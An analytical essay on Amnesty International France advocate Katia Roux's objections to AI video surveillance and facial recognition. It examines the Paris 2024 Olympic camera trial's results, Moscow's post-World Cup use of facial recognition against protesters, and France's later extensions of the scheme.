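# Katia Roux's human-rights case against AI surveillance

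## Who Katia Roux is and what she objects to

Katia Roux is the advocacy officer for technology and human rights at Amnesty International France. She opposes two uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in streets, stations and stadiums. One is algorithmic video surveillance, software that analyses camera images and alerts an operator to predefined events, such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag. The other is facial recognition, software that identifies a person by comparing an image of their face with stored images. She argues that these tools deter people from protesting and speaking freely, disproportionately harm groups that already face discrimination, have no demonstrated security benefits, and end up being used for more than the purpose that justified them.

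Roux makes that case in France, where it matters most for the rest of Europe. A law of 19 May 2023 allowed AI video surveillance for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Paris, making France the first EU member state to legalise it. The authorities presented the scheme as an experiment and called facial recognition a red line.

### Her post and public record

Roux's work extends beyond cameras. Gonnu (2026), in *Amnesty International France et la LDH*, the listing for the 2 June 2026 episode of the radio programme "Libre à vous !", gives her title as "chargée de plaidoyer" for technology and human rights. The free-software association April produces the programme. Roux appeared with Maryse Artiguelong of the Ligue des droits de l'homme, the French human rights league, in an episode on how human-rights organisations take up digital questions. She has also been a guest on a podcast of the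 Avignon theatre festival, Festival d'Avignon's *À la jeunesse les micros #3 Through quiet dreaming*, about AI-made images, false stories on social media and algorithms that reinforce control and discrimination.

On 25 March 2026, Roux gave sworn evidence to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependencies. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 9* (2026), she spoke mostly about online platforms: their business model of profiling and targeted advertising, Facebook's role in the atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and Amnesty's complaint against TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act. She mentioned policing only in passing, warning that the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law, could open the way to unlawful surveillance and discriminatory profiling in welfare and law enforcement. That warning was about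 European legislation, so it isn't evidence of her view of the Olympic cameras.

Roux gave her views on cameras in the press during the Olympic period, mainly in a June 2024 interview with the news site Context. She called the Games "a huge opportunity to test this type of surveillance", said security was the pretext, and warned that the Games would prepare the ground for facial recognition. Her press quotations are short, and much of the detailed reasoning comes from Amnesty's own documents, which give the organization's arguments rather than her personal ones.

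### From camera to alert, from face to name

Algorithmic video surveillance (in French *vidéosurveillance algorithmique*, or VSA) uses software to search live video from existing cameras for patterns that its developers trained it to find. When the software detects one, it alerts a human operator, who checks the image and decides whether to respond. Manchester Metropolitan University's *AI-driven Mass Surveillance at 2024 Olympics* (2024) describes this process and names the four French companies that developed software for the Games: Videtics, Orange Business, ChapsVision and Wintics.

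French law confined the software to eight events. As Context lists them, they are:

- movement against the flow of traffic
- people in prohibited zones
- crowd movement
- overcrowding
- abandoned packages
- the presence or use of weapons
- a body on the ground
- fire

None of these requires identifying anyone. An operator who learns that someone has collapsed on platform 2 does not need to know who it is, and the software does not need to identify the person either.

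Facial recognition is designed to identify people by name. According to La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association, an algorithm picks out key points on a photograph of a face, derives a faceprint from them, and quickly compares it with those of other photographs in a database. If the database also holds names, as a staff directory or a police file does, a match links the face to a civil identity.

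Amnesty International's call for a ban on facial recognition concerns identification, which its teaching booklet *Surveillance numérique étatique et droits humains* (2026) distinguishes from authentication. Authentication compares a face with that person's stored data, as when somebody unlocks a phone or passes an airport gate. Identification, which engineers call one-to-many, compares a face from a crowd with a whole database. Police can do this live, as the cameras film, or later, from recordings and photographs.

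Errors by the two technologies also have different consequences. A false alert from the first may send a guard to check a bag whose owner is standing beside it, while a false match from the second may send the police after the wrong person.

Accounts differ on how firm the line is between detecting an event and identifying a person. Matthias Houllier, co-founder of Wintics, told Context that the design of his company's product made it "absolutely impossible" for users or even advanced engineers to turn it to facial recognition. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, replied in effect that the infrastructure is "always one software update away" from the most invasive kinds of surveillance. Both may be right, because Houllier was describing only one product, and the cameras and control rooms that Leufer had in mind stay in place when a city changes its supplier.

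Amnesty gives less weight than the vendors do to the distinction between identifying people and analysing their behaviour. Amnesty International France's *Fiche thématique : Surveillance en France* (2023), a briefing for members, argues that AI which analyses or predicts people's behaviour, emotions or intentions can be just as intrusive as AI which identifies them. Of the eight events, this argument fits those that involve assessing someone's behaviour, such as a man walking the wrong way through a station, better than those that don't, such as a fire.

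Amnesty sometimes fails to distinguish facial recognition from other AI surveillance. *Impact of Digital and AI-Assisted Surveillance on Assembly and Association Rights* (2026), its submission to a United Nations expert on freedom of assembly, lists the Olympic cameras under facial recognition, which the French scheme excluded. Objections to one-to-many face matching do not necessarily apply to an alarm for abandoned luggage.

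### The test a restriction has to pass

Privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly are not absolute rights. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Amnesty invokes against facial recognition, forbids only "arbitrary" interference with private life. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds France, allows a state to restrict these rights if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as public safety, and is "necessary in a democratic society".

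Lawyers read that last phrase as requiring necessity and proportionality, meaning that the restriction must be needed for the aim and must do no more harm to rights than the aim warrants. For example, software that watches for crowd surges at a station entrance has a legitimate aim, which is to prevent a crush. The authorities would still have to show that the software spots surges that staff miss or notice too late, and that barriers or extra stewards would not work as well. Even then, the gain would have to justify analysing the movements of every passenger who comes through.

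The state bears the burden of showing this, so Roux and other critics do not have to prove that the cameras are useless.

### How her argument runs

Roux's case begins with the right to privacy. Alice and Nathan, writing in a French school newspaper, quote her objection that the algorithm will analyse "behavioural and bodily data". Cameras already film the street, but most of what they record goes unseen. Cannes has 884 cameras, one for every 84 residents, which is more than a control room could watch at once. Software can monitor all of them all day, so people who would once have gone unnoticed in the footage are assessed by a machine each time they pass a camera.

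That in turn damages expression and assembly, since people who believe they are being watched may think twice before joining a gathering or speaking their mind. This chilling effect, in which people give up a lawful act because they know or think they are watched, does not depend on anybody misusing the images.

Amnesty's evidence on equality comes from outside France. *Sommet mondial pour l'action sur l'IA* (2025), Amnesty International France's press kit for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, cites the organisation's research in the United States, India and the occupied Palestinian territories, which found that digital surveillance and facial recognition reproduce discrimination against racial and ethnic minorities. Much of this evidence concerns facial recognition, and it cannot establish that French event-detection software discriminates. Amnesty International France reflects this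 difference in its members' briefing, where it says that facial and remote biometric recognition have already caused serious harm, but that the Olympic cameras *can* infringe privacy and non-discrimination and *can* deter people from assembling.

The next step in the argument is that, according to the same briefing, nobody has demonstrated that AI video surveillance is effective against crime or terrorism. If so, it fails the test of necessity however intrusive it is, because a restriction that does not advance its aim cannot be necessary for it. The school newspaper attributes a stronger claim to Roux, that this kind of surveillance has never produced results. That wording is the pupils' paraphrase and the claim is much harder to defend, so it is fairer to judge her by the briefing's version.

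Even that version can be answered in two ways. A government can say that it needs a trial to get the missing evidence, so the lack of evidence is a poor reason to forbid one. Crime and terrorism are also a narrow measure of a system that is meant to detect fires, overcrowding and people who have collapsed as well. It might do nothing about terrorism and still save someone from being crushed. Amnesty International France objects more broadly to what it calls "technosolutionism". It says that before a state automates anything, it should ask what the system will cost, what it may do to rights, and whether technology can solve the underlying problem at all. In its view, more cameras will not cure delinquency in public space.

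Roux argues that limits on AI surveillance do not hold, even if a government restricts it to eight events, rules out facial recognition and sets an end date. Her concern is function creep, the spread of a tool from the purpose that justified it to other purposes, places or periods, and she expects facial recognition to follow the Olympic cameras. She equally distrusts bans with exceptions. Campaigners had complained that exceptions in legislation would let "competent authorities" use facial recognition in matters such as migration and national security. "This is not a ban," Roux told Context. She thought the legislation gave the police permission to use the technology, and that the exceptions covered the most problematic situations.

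This last link in her argument changes what has to be judged. The government asks for a judgment on eight events over a fixed period. If Roux is right about function creep, the judgment should cover everything the same installation is likely to do later, and the scheme looks much less proportionate. If she is wrong, she is condemning a modest tool for the faults of a different one. Her claim is a prediction about how institutions will behave, so only their conduct can confirm it.

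### What Amnesty demands

The French demands are set out in a petition to the President of the Republic, Amnesty International France's *La France ne doit pas devenir la championne de la surveillance*. It calls on France to:

- end the algorithmic video surveillance scheme in the 2024 Olympic law
- prohibit biometric recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by bodily traits
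- press within the EU for an AI regulation that bans mass surveillance and discriminatory targeted surveillance
- support a worldwide ban on the use, development, production, sale and export of facial recognition systems for identification, by state bodies and private companies alike

Amnesty's last demand is unusually broad because it would cut off the supply of the software as well as ban its use by police. A ban on police use alone would leave a French company free to build the software and sell it abroad. A separate petition, Amnesty International France's *La reconnaissance faciale dans nos villes* (2025), addresses its call for a global ban to states at the United Nations.

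The wording has also become stricter over time. In June 2020, Amnesty sought to ban the technology "for mass surveillance purposes", according to Biometric Update's *Amnesty pushes for ban on facial recognition use for mass surveillance*. A police force could avoid that ban by saying its purpose was to find one suspect. The phrase "for identification" would cover that case too, because it describes what the software does, regardless of the police's stated purpose.

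Amnesty International supports safeguards as well as bans. In *Recording Dissent* (2024), on police cameras at Dutch protests, it called for a ban on mass surveillance tools and for robust safeguards on all camera surveillance of demonstrations. In its submission to the UN expert, it described safeguards as a precondition for any surveillance technology and asked that those who deploy AI systems publish a human-rights impact assessment before each deployment. Roux told the National Assembly that European rules on platforms, though imperfect, were the best protection available.

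Amnesty International France holds that neither governments nor companies should ever use facial recognition in public spaces, because no technical or legal protection could completely remove the risk.

Part of the reasoning is about design. To find one wanted face in a crowd, a live facial recognition system has to scan every face, even if a judge shortens the list of wanted people. Amnesty International makes a similar argument about spyware such as Pegasus, which by default gives access to everything on a phone, so it cannot be limited to what an investigation needs. The rest of the reasoning is about loopholes. Incomplete safeguards allow some abuses, which multiply wherever there are gaps. Amnesty's example is the EU's AI Act, whose transparency and accountability rules contain exceptions for law enforcement, national security and border control.

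The design argument is the better of the two, though it is weaker when the police work retrospectively. Comparing a suspect's photograph with an existing file scans no passers-by, so the objection then has to be about who is in the file and how they got there. The argument from loopholes sets a standard that few police powers could meet. Phone taps and firearms also carry risks that no rule entirely removes, and democracies permit both under regulation. Amnesty replies that here the risk of abuse is too great and the consequences too grave, which is a judgment of degree. The European Court of Human Rights has been less absolute. In *Zakharov v. Russia*, a case on secret interception of communications that Amnesty cites, the court reasoned that the mere threat of surveillance can interfere with rights where people have no effective protection against abuse. That supports Amnesty's account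 of the harm, but it also suggests that effective protection would reduce it.

None of this fully applies to the Olympic cameras, which can raise an alarm about a crowd without comparing faces with a database. Amnesty's demand to end that scheme therefore depends much more on whether the software worked and whether the state kept to its limits.

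## The Paris Olympics trial: did AI cameras improve security?

### The case for the cameras

The French authorities presented the Games as the equivalent of 42 simultaneous world championships. They expected more than 13 million spectators at about fifty sites, and planned an opening ceremony along the Seine and a cluster of competitions within ten square kilometres of central Paris. They also judged the terrorist threat to be high. After the security failures at the Champions League football final in May 2022, the government's delegate for major sporting events and a Senate inquiry had both recommended a law that would let software analyse camera images.

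Nobody was watching most of the cameras France already had. SNCF, the national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, according to *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation) that French law set up to assess the trial. This matters for abandoned luggage, because SNCF sets up a security perimeter around 14,000 abandoned objects in an average year. An early alert, while the owner is probably still in the station, could avoid stopping the line. If the bag does hold a bomb, the alert would let staff clear the area sooner.

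The law also limited the software to drawing an operator's attention to an image. It could not use biometrics or cross-check against other personal data, and no decision about anyone could be based on an alert alone. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, accepted the scheme in view of these and other guarantees. The authorities did not promise that it would work. *Les JOP 2024* (2024), an article on the technology of the Games, described the aim as finding out "sans a priori" (without preconceptions) what algorithms could contribute.

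Amnesty International France objected in a May 2023 briefing that nobody had shown the technology to work against crime or terrorism. In March that year, it had joined 37 other groups in an open letter that, according to TechRadar's *The 2024 Paris Olympics are gone*, said the measures breached the principles of necessity and proportionality.

The value of the underlying cameras was also in doubt. In 2020 the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, found no overall correlation between the presence of public cameras and the level of street crime or the share of cases solved. Renaissance Numérique (2023), a digital policy think tank, regretted that the Olympic bill did not address whether existing cameras worked or were worth their cost. The audit office's finding is limited evidence against the new software, because towns may install cameras where crime is already high, which can hide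 an effect, and because ordinary cameras often help only after the event, whereas the software is supposed to raise an alarm during it. Even so, the government could not claim that the existing cameras were proven to work.

The pupils Alice and Nathan attribute to Roux the stronger claim that such surveillance has never produced results, but they name no interview as their source. The trial's results are still a test of the claim, even if Roux did not make it.

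### Who used the software, and for how much

Four organisations took part: the Paris police, SNCF, the RATP (which runs the Paris metro) and Cannes, the only municipality that chose to. They first used the software operationally on 19 April 2024, for a Black Eyed Peas concert. By the end of December they had used it at 33 events, in about 70 places and with about 800 cameras at the peak. The legal authorisation ran until 31 March 2025, so the committee's report, dated January, does not cover the last tests.

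The evaluation mostly covers one product. The state chose the suppliers centrally, and Wintics won the contracts for the Paris region and for transport, so the police, SNCF and the RATP all used its software. Only Cannes used Videtics's software. ChapsVision won a third regional contract, but nobody ran a trial in its area. The state also excluded drones and software that keeps learning from the images it analyses, though operators could adjust the settings.

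By 6 January 2025 the interior ministry had committed about €886,000 to the contract. The RATP accounted for €385,000 of that, SNCF for €238,000, the police for €222,000 and Cannes for €41,000. These are small sums for Olympic security, though they exclude the time staff spent setting up the system and handling its alerts.

The police made little use of the AI software during the Olympics. Officials had said beforehand that the tools would not be fully operational before the Games, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Paris Olympics crowd scans fuel AI surveillance fears*. The police usually used the software on fewer than ten cameras per site, to look for one to three of the eight types of event.

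### What the committee could measure

The committee had an independent chair and two groups. One consisted of members of parliament and specialists in data protection, technology and civil liberties. The other represented the services that used the software, including the police, SNCF and the RATP. Members visited control rooms before, during and after the Games and questioned the people at the screens. The operators supplied the figures, and each devised its own indicators.

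A false negative occurs when the software misses something it should flag, such as an abandoned bag. To count false negatives, someone has to watch the same images and note what the software missed, or stage incidents and see whether it reacts. The committee repeatedly asked for checks on a sample of images, but only some operators did them, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to test the software by leaving bags or walking into closed areas.

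The figures therefore show how often an alert was correct, but very little about how many incidents went undetected. For example, there was trouble with overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July 2024. SNCF later found that none of the cameras it had set to detect overcrowding had been in a position to see it.

The results for the eight events follow. The numbers are examples from single operators, and "false" means the operator rejected the alert.

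| Event | Example | Committee's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a prohibited zone | RATP, Olympics: 1,546 alerts, 21% false | Satisfactory |
| Movement against the flow | Police, Paralympics: 21 alerts, none false | Satisfactory |
| Overcrowding | RATP, Olympics: 346 alerts, 12% false | Satisfactory |
| Crowd movement | Police, Paralympics: 2 alerts, none false | Uncertain |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics: 193 alerts, 78% false | Uneven |
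| Weapons | Cannes only: many false alerts, fewer later | Uneven |
| Fire | Police, Paralympics: 7 alerts, 3 false | Very poor |
| Person on the ground | Police abandoned it after the set-up phase | Very poor |

The software did best at geometric tasks: detecting line crossings, direction of movement and crowd density. It did worst when the task required identifying an object or a person's reason for being there. Both products confused fires with flashing lights and illuminated signs. In Cannes the software classed a pavement as a fallen person. Its weapon detector reacted to people who stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, but missed some of the guns police officers were carrying.

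The good results also need some discounting. Operators often set high thresholds to spare their staff, which reduces false alerts but also makes the software less likely to detect anything. The RATP set the speed that triggers a crowd-movement alert so high that it received none during the Games. The French government's Olympic delegation wrote in its contribution to the report that the trial had demonstrated technical performance on crowd movements, but two alerts from the police and a handful elsewhere are too few to support that claim.

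SNCF's figures show that few of the abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics were useful. The software raised 270 alerts. Staff rejected 168 of them (62%), mostly because the software had flagged station furniture (94 cases) or puddles, reflections and lighting (35). The other 102 were correct, but 81 of those were for unattended cleaning equipment. SNCF considered only the remaining 21 relevant, 8% of the total, and none of them led to an intervention.

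The number of alerts matters more than the share that are false. An operator can quickly dismiss a picture of a bench, and one SNCF operator told the committee that the false alerts did not bother him. Five of the six SNCF operators who answered an internal survey wanted the trials to continue. But at the Cannes film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, about two a minute around the clock, for one police officer per shift. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none of these required anyone to go and look. Cannes later chose its cameras better and raised the alert thresholds, and its officers became much more favourable to the system.

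### What happened after the alerts

The evaluation committee described the number of interventions that depended on the software as extremely low relative to the technical and financial resources involved. It counted one for the Paris police, an intrusion at the rowing and canoeing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF had seven over the whole trial, six for people in prohibited areas and one for an abandoned object at the Gare du Nord, where staff set up a perimeter and called in a dog team. Cannes had one check, on a suspected weapon at the Christmas market that turned out to be a blunt katana won at a funfair stall.

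The RATP's total is less clear. In its contribution, the company claimed 62 operational interventions based directly on an alert. The committee wrote that staff had passed 62 cases to the security control room for further checks, and that only some of these had led to an intervention. The committee's description fits the detailed figures better, since the RATP counted 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics and passed 14 on.

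SNCF's contract cost about €34,000 per intervention. This is a crude measure, since the money also paid for a test, and it doesn't measure the value of an individual case. One of the seven interventions involved a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who was prepared to crawl under a locomotive. If the alert prevented a death, few people would think €34,000 too much.

The committee attributes the low numbers mainly to the exceptional number of police officers, soldiers, private guards and volunteers at the Games, who could see most things for themselves. At one stadium, the police had pointed an AI camera at a side entrance where officers were already checking everyone who came in. The software was less useful during the Olympics than at ordinary concerts and matches, although the Olympics were the reason for authorising it.

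The software was most useful where there were too few staff to see everything but enough to respond. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the cameras covered a large closed area with no permanent patrols, across the river from the competitions. Wind in the branches, animals and insects set off many false alerts, but officers on bicycles could reach a real intruder fairly quickly, and drones helped them check alerts. SNCF likewise left the software out of stations that were full of security staff and those where nobody could have arrived in time.

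The committee described the software's operational value as "limited but real". It based "limited" on counts of alerts and interventions, and "real" on less tangible benefits. Operators could focus on images that might matter, managers could place their teams better, and a check that finds nothing may still help prevent an incident. These points are reasonable, but the committee had no measure of how often they applied, and much of the evidence for them came from services that wanted to keep the software. In September 2024, several months before the evaluation appeared, the prefect of police told a parliamentary committee that he was very much in favour of renewing it.

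### Crime, terrorism and the burden of proof

The Games passed off well. Both houses of parliament considered their security a success, according to *Les libertés à l'épreuve des grands événements* (2025), an opinion of the national human rights commission (CNCDH). But the commission also noted that the state had deployed a very heavy police presence, numerous administrative restrictions and an exceptional number of private guards alongside the cameras. Because these measures were used together, the success of the Games does not show which of them made the difference, and the intervention figures suggest that the software contributed very little.

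The trial therefore did not disprove Amnesty's 2023 claim. The interventions dealt with abandoned objects and with people in places where they should not have been. None of the interventions the committee described stopped an attack, and the committee gave no comparison of crime with and without the software.

The pupils were wrong to say that the trial bore no fruit. The system found a person on the Eurostar tracks, which is a small result, and one for railway safety rather than against terrorism. The trial did not prove the technology useless either. The committee wrote that it could in no way support a general judgment on AI in video surveillance, because it covered exceptional events and very few products. The Sénat, in a later report with a chapter called "stop ou encore ?" (stop or carry on?), also found that the trial had not allowed a proper evaluation. The government has nonetheless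 sought to prolong it through article 35 of the bill for the 2030 Winter Games.

An inconclusive result favors the critics of the cameras, because the burden of proof is on the state. Better statistics would not have settled whether the cameras were necessary, because the committee stated at the outset that it would not consider alternative technical solutions. It did not ask whether a fence, a motion sensor or two more guards would have worked as well at Vaires-sur-Marne. The police did report that the cameras usefully complement intrusion detectors, since an officer can see what triggered the alarm before sending anyone. This supports using the cameras in closed areas at night, but not in a crowded metro corridor.

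Sometimes officers could solve a problem by reviewing ordinary footage. After fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes were damaged three nights running, the police considered setting the software to detect anyone who approached. The law did not strictly allow this, and the paperwork would have taken too long, so officers reviewed the camera footage themselves and found that a marten had damaged the cables.

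### Can it be both useless and dangerous?

Critics of the cameras argue both that the software cannot tell a bench from a suitcase and that it threatens democracy. Under the proportionality test, these complaints support each other, since even a modest intrusion is hard to justify if it achieves almost nothing. Outside that test they seem to conflict, because it is hard to see how software that unreliable could threaten democracy.

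Some of the harm also does not depend on accuracy. The chilling effect requires only that people believe they are being watched. The law required public notice of the trial, and the RATP put up posters on platforms and at the entrances of the stations concerned. Passengers who read them learned that software was analysing the images, but not that most of its luggage alerts were false alarms. The posters could have put people off however well the software worked, and counts of alerts cannot show whether they did.

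Other dangers arise only if the tool works. The police cannot use software to follow a demonstration if it cannot recognise one. The pupils claim that surveillance never bears fruit, but their next example is Russia's use of facial recognition to arrest opponents, which was a success for those making the arrests. Critics have to say what the tool does well and what it does badly to avoid contradicting themselves.

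The French trial showed that surveillance software can disappoint as a defence against terrorism and still help police control a protest. The software was poor at recognising weapons, fires and abandoned bags, the signs most closely linked to an attack or an emergency. It was good at counting people and detecting when they entered an area or moved the wrong way, which is also useful at a protest. Police staff suggested to the committee that the technology be used in public-order policing, for instance when a march suddenly changes direction. The trial did not permit this use.

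The argument from poor performance may also go out of date. The results are for products that the state bought in late 2023, and the committee expected newer systems, which combine language models with models that interpret images, to perform very well but be harder to regulate. Software that reliably distinguished a weapon from a pushchair would answer much of the complaint about effectiveness and strengthen the government's case on necessity. It could also extract far more information about everyone else in the picture, which would give Roux more reason to worry about privacy. Amnesty's objection never depended on the error rate. Amnesty International's *France* (2023), a statement issued before the National Assembly's vote, called AI-driven mass surveillance "a dangerous political project" before anyone knew how the cameras would perform.

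## Russia's World Cup and France's extensions: surveillance that outlasts its purpose

### What Roux predicts

Roux objected to the Olympic cameras largely because she expected them to lead to facial recognition. In an interview that the Thomson Reuters Foundation published on 12 June 2024, she described the Games as a test "under the guise of security issues". Nobody planned to use facial recognition at the Games, but Amnesty was already campaigning against it. Roux told Context that it would be "too late" if campaigners waited until it was in use.

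Roux warns of three kinds of spread. A tool can stay in use past its end date, it can move to new places and uses, or software that identifies people can replace software that detects events. Each needs its own evidence, because one can happen without the others. For example, a city could keep a crowd counter for twenty years without identifying anyone, and a police force could buy facial recognition without first running a trial.

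Roux's view that a ban with exceptions is really an authorisation has a practical basis. To look for even one suspect with live facial recognition, the police need connected cameras, matching software and a database of faces. Once an exception lets them acquire these, only a legal rule separates occasional use from routine use. But the law also protects homes from police searches, with exceptions, and few people would call that protection an illusion. Much depends on how wide the exception is and who has to approve its use. The exceptions for national security and migration, which campaigners complained about, are wide.

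Other French bodies accept limited exceptions. The evaluation committee recommended that any future law keep the ban on facial recognition "outside the judicial context". It also noted that the national human rights commission, France's official human rights adviser, would allow biometric identification to prevent a serious and imminent threat to life. Roux's position is therefore stricter than the commission's.

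### Moscow before and after the World Cup

The pupils Alice and Nathan paraphrase Roux as saying that Russia authorised facial recognition for the 2018 football World Cup, kept it afterwards and used it to arrest opponents. There is good evidence that Russia kept the technology and used it against opponents, but its use did not start with the World Cup.

Moscow had connected more than 3,000 cameras to a live facial recognition system by September 2017. The Bell's *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology* reports that the city first used such cameras on 12 June 2017, a year before the World Cup, at protests led by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. An anonymous blogger later published photographs and personal data of participants.

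The World Cup let the authorities test the technology on a larger scale. *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, cites the head of the state defence conglomerate Rostec, who said that about 500 cameras ran software from the Russian company NtechLab and helped police detain about 180 people. The Moscow Times' *Facial Recognition Tech Leads to World Cup Arrest* (2018) reports that the first fan Moscow police arrested this way was on a federal wanted list for theft, an arrest few people would object to.

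The technology "quietly stayed in place" after the fans left, according to a Coda Story report that The Moscow Times (2019) also carried. In August 2018, weeks after the final, police stopped Mikhail Aksel, an activist in a small opposition party, at Sportivnaya metro station. The station serves the Luzhniki stadium, and the city had tested the system there for the World Cup. Officers told him that the security system had identified him as a wanted criminal. The profile on their screen listed no charges or case number. It showed only that an officer from the interior ministry's Center for Combating Extremism had added his name. This is the closest link between the tournament and the pursuit of opponents, though it rests on Aksel's account.

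The evidence for later years is much broader. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that Moscow's cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. In 2022 the police also began to detain people before they could protest, and OVD-Info counted at least 141 such detentions that year. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. None of them faced charges, and all but one said they understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them.

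Official documents rarely mention facial recognition. OVD-Info found references to it in only six first-instance rulings on protest cases in 2021. The group inferred wider use from the number of arrests made after protests, from what officers told detainees, and from case files that gave a percentage similarity between two faces. One of those files recorded a 77.87% match for a man wearing a medical mask.

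*Kremlin Leaks* (Carlson, Laine and colleagues, 2024) traces the system that police used against Navalny's supporters to NtechLab's World Cup software. The EU sanctioned the company in July 2023. NtechLab's chief executive had told The Bell that the government did not ask the company to analyse data on protesters, and that the video streams and databases did not belong to it. That may be true, but it doesn't establish what the police did with the software. The Moscow metro has also used algorithms from two other Russian companies, so not every later arrest there can be traced to the World Cup product.

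The Russian case shows that surveillance can long outlast a sporting event and serve political repression. But Moscow had used its system at protests from the beginning, so the case isn't an example of a harmless tool changing its purpose. It is also weak evidence on whether event detection leads to facial recognition, because the system identified faces from the start.

### What the European Court of Human Rights decided

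The main legal test of Moscow's system came from a one-man protest. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist then facing prosecution for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on Telegram, identified him in less than two days and arrested him in the metro a week after his protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not giving notice of a demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

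Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record its use. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights still accepted that they had, because nobody had offered another explanation for how they identified him so quickly and the Russian government did not deny using the technology. The government had also defended the arrest by citing a decree on metro cameras that detect and identify "target persons", and the judges read this as an implicit admission.

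The court unanimously found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It held that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification, and that a peaceful protest held without prior notice fell far short of providing it. It also accepted that using the technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on expression and assembly. This last finding supports a central part of Roux's case, although the judges reasoned from the nature of the technology and did not measure how many people were deterred from protesting.

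The judgment does not support Amnesty's call for a total ban. The court said it was not deciding whether facial recognition could be justified in general, and it accepted that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. In the legal commentary *Glukhin v. Russia*, Cocito (2024) likewise interprets the judgment to mean that the technology is highly intrusive but not inherently incompatible with fundamental rights.

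The court also criticised Russian law for setting no limits on when police could use facial recognition or whom they could target. France's Olympic law, by contrast, listed eight permitted events, banned biometrics and set an end date. The French record can test the part of Roux's argument that concerns whether those limits last.

### France's moving end date

The French trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. The government tried to extend it to 2027 through an amendment to a transport security bill, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck the extension down on 24 April 2025, according to *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, a written question to the interior minister from the Socialist deputy Bouloux (2025). The court ruled on procedural grounds because the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025)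 explained in a submission to the court. The decision therefore did not settle whether a longer trial would be proportionate.

The trial ended on schedule and was not immediately extended. On 17 December 2025, more than eight months later, deputies were still debating whether to extend the measures to the 2030 Winter Games, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025).

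Parliament then used the bill for the 2030 Games to revive the trial until the end of 2027. The Games take place in February 2030, so the new authorisation would have expired more than two years before the event meant to justify it. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) calls the Games a pretext, and the dates give that accusation some support.

The next extension came within months. RIPOST, a law on everyday security, mostly drew attention for its penalties for illegal raves and dangerous driving. The government also used it to move the trial's end date from 2027 to 2030. It did so through an amendment that, according to Assemblée nationale records, was meant to restore an article on the cameras to the bill. The Ecologists and the Socialists proposed keeping 2027, and the Ecologists' counter-amendment argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown the software to be effective.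 Parliament adopted the law on 21 July 2026, according to RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants* (2026), and the Conseil constitutionnel upheld almost all of it. A trial meant to last less than two years may now continue, with one interruption, until more than seven years after the original law.

The French government can fairly reply that it extended the trial openly. Ministers tabled the amendments, opponents could contest them, parliament voted and the constitutional court rejected one attempt. Russian police, by contrast, rarely acknowledged in case files that they had used facial recognition. Parliament is also entitled to change its mind, and an inconclusive trial can be a reason to collect more evidence. But Roux predicted that the limits would not last, and on the end date the record supports her, even though parliament moved it by a public vote.

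### From events to buildings, shops and protests

The 2023 law allowed the software only to secure sporting, recreational and cultural events at risk because of their size or circumstances. RIPOST adds buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. La Quadrature du Net reports that authorisations can last up to three months and be renewed for as long as the threat persists, which it says could make them almost permanent. In September 2026 it was still waiting for the ministerial order that would list the buildings.

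Supporters answer that the tool has not changed. According to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, it uses no facial recognition, identifies nobody and makes no automated decisions. The government's amendment also required the authorities to suspend an authorisation as soon as its conditions no longer applied. These are real safeguards, and La Quadrature describes changes to dates, places and durations without mentioning new types of event for the software to detect. Even so, the purpose has already spread to a limited extent, because a building that is permanently at risk could keep its cameras under analysis for years, long after a concert would have ended.

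Using the technology in shops would take it further from its original justification. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’utilisation par les commerçants d’outils d’analyse* (2026) would let retailers use automatic video analysis against theft, again as a trial, until 31 December 2027. Deputies passed it at first reading on 16 February 2026. The deputy Paul Midy later tried to add the same measure to RIPOST, but a joint committee of the two houses removed it. La Quadrature says that many supermarkets install such software anyway, although France's highest administrative court and its data protection authority, the CNIL, have found it unlawful. The companies involved include Veesion, which had no part in the Games, so this is not the Olympic software moving into shops. But lawmakers are reusing the idea of a temporary trial for a much less serious problem than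 terrorism.

In October 2026, two senators, David Margueritte and Olivier Bitz, made the proposal closest to Roux's main concern. They included algorithmic video surveillance in a set of proposals on policing demonstrations, alongside a power for the authorities to ban individuals from protesting. *Maintien de l'ordre* (2026), published by Au Poste, which strongly opposes the plan, describes it as an expansion of surveillance. The plan is still only a proposal, but if parliament adopted it, software first authorised for concerts and matches could be used to monitor political marches.

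### How close is facial recognition?

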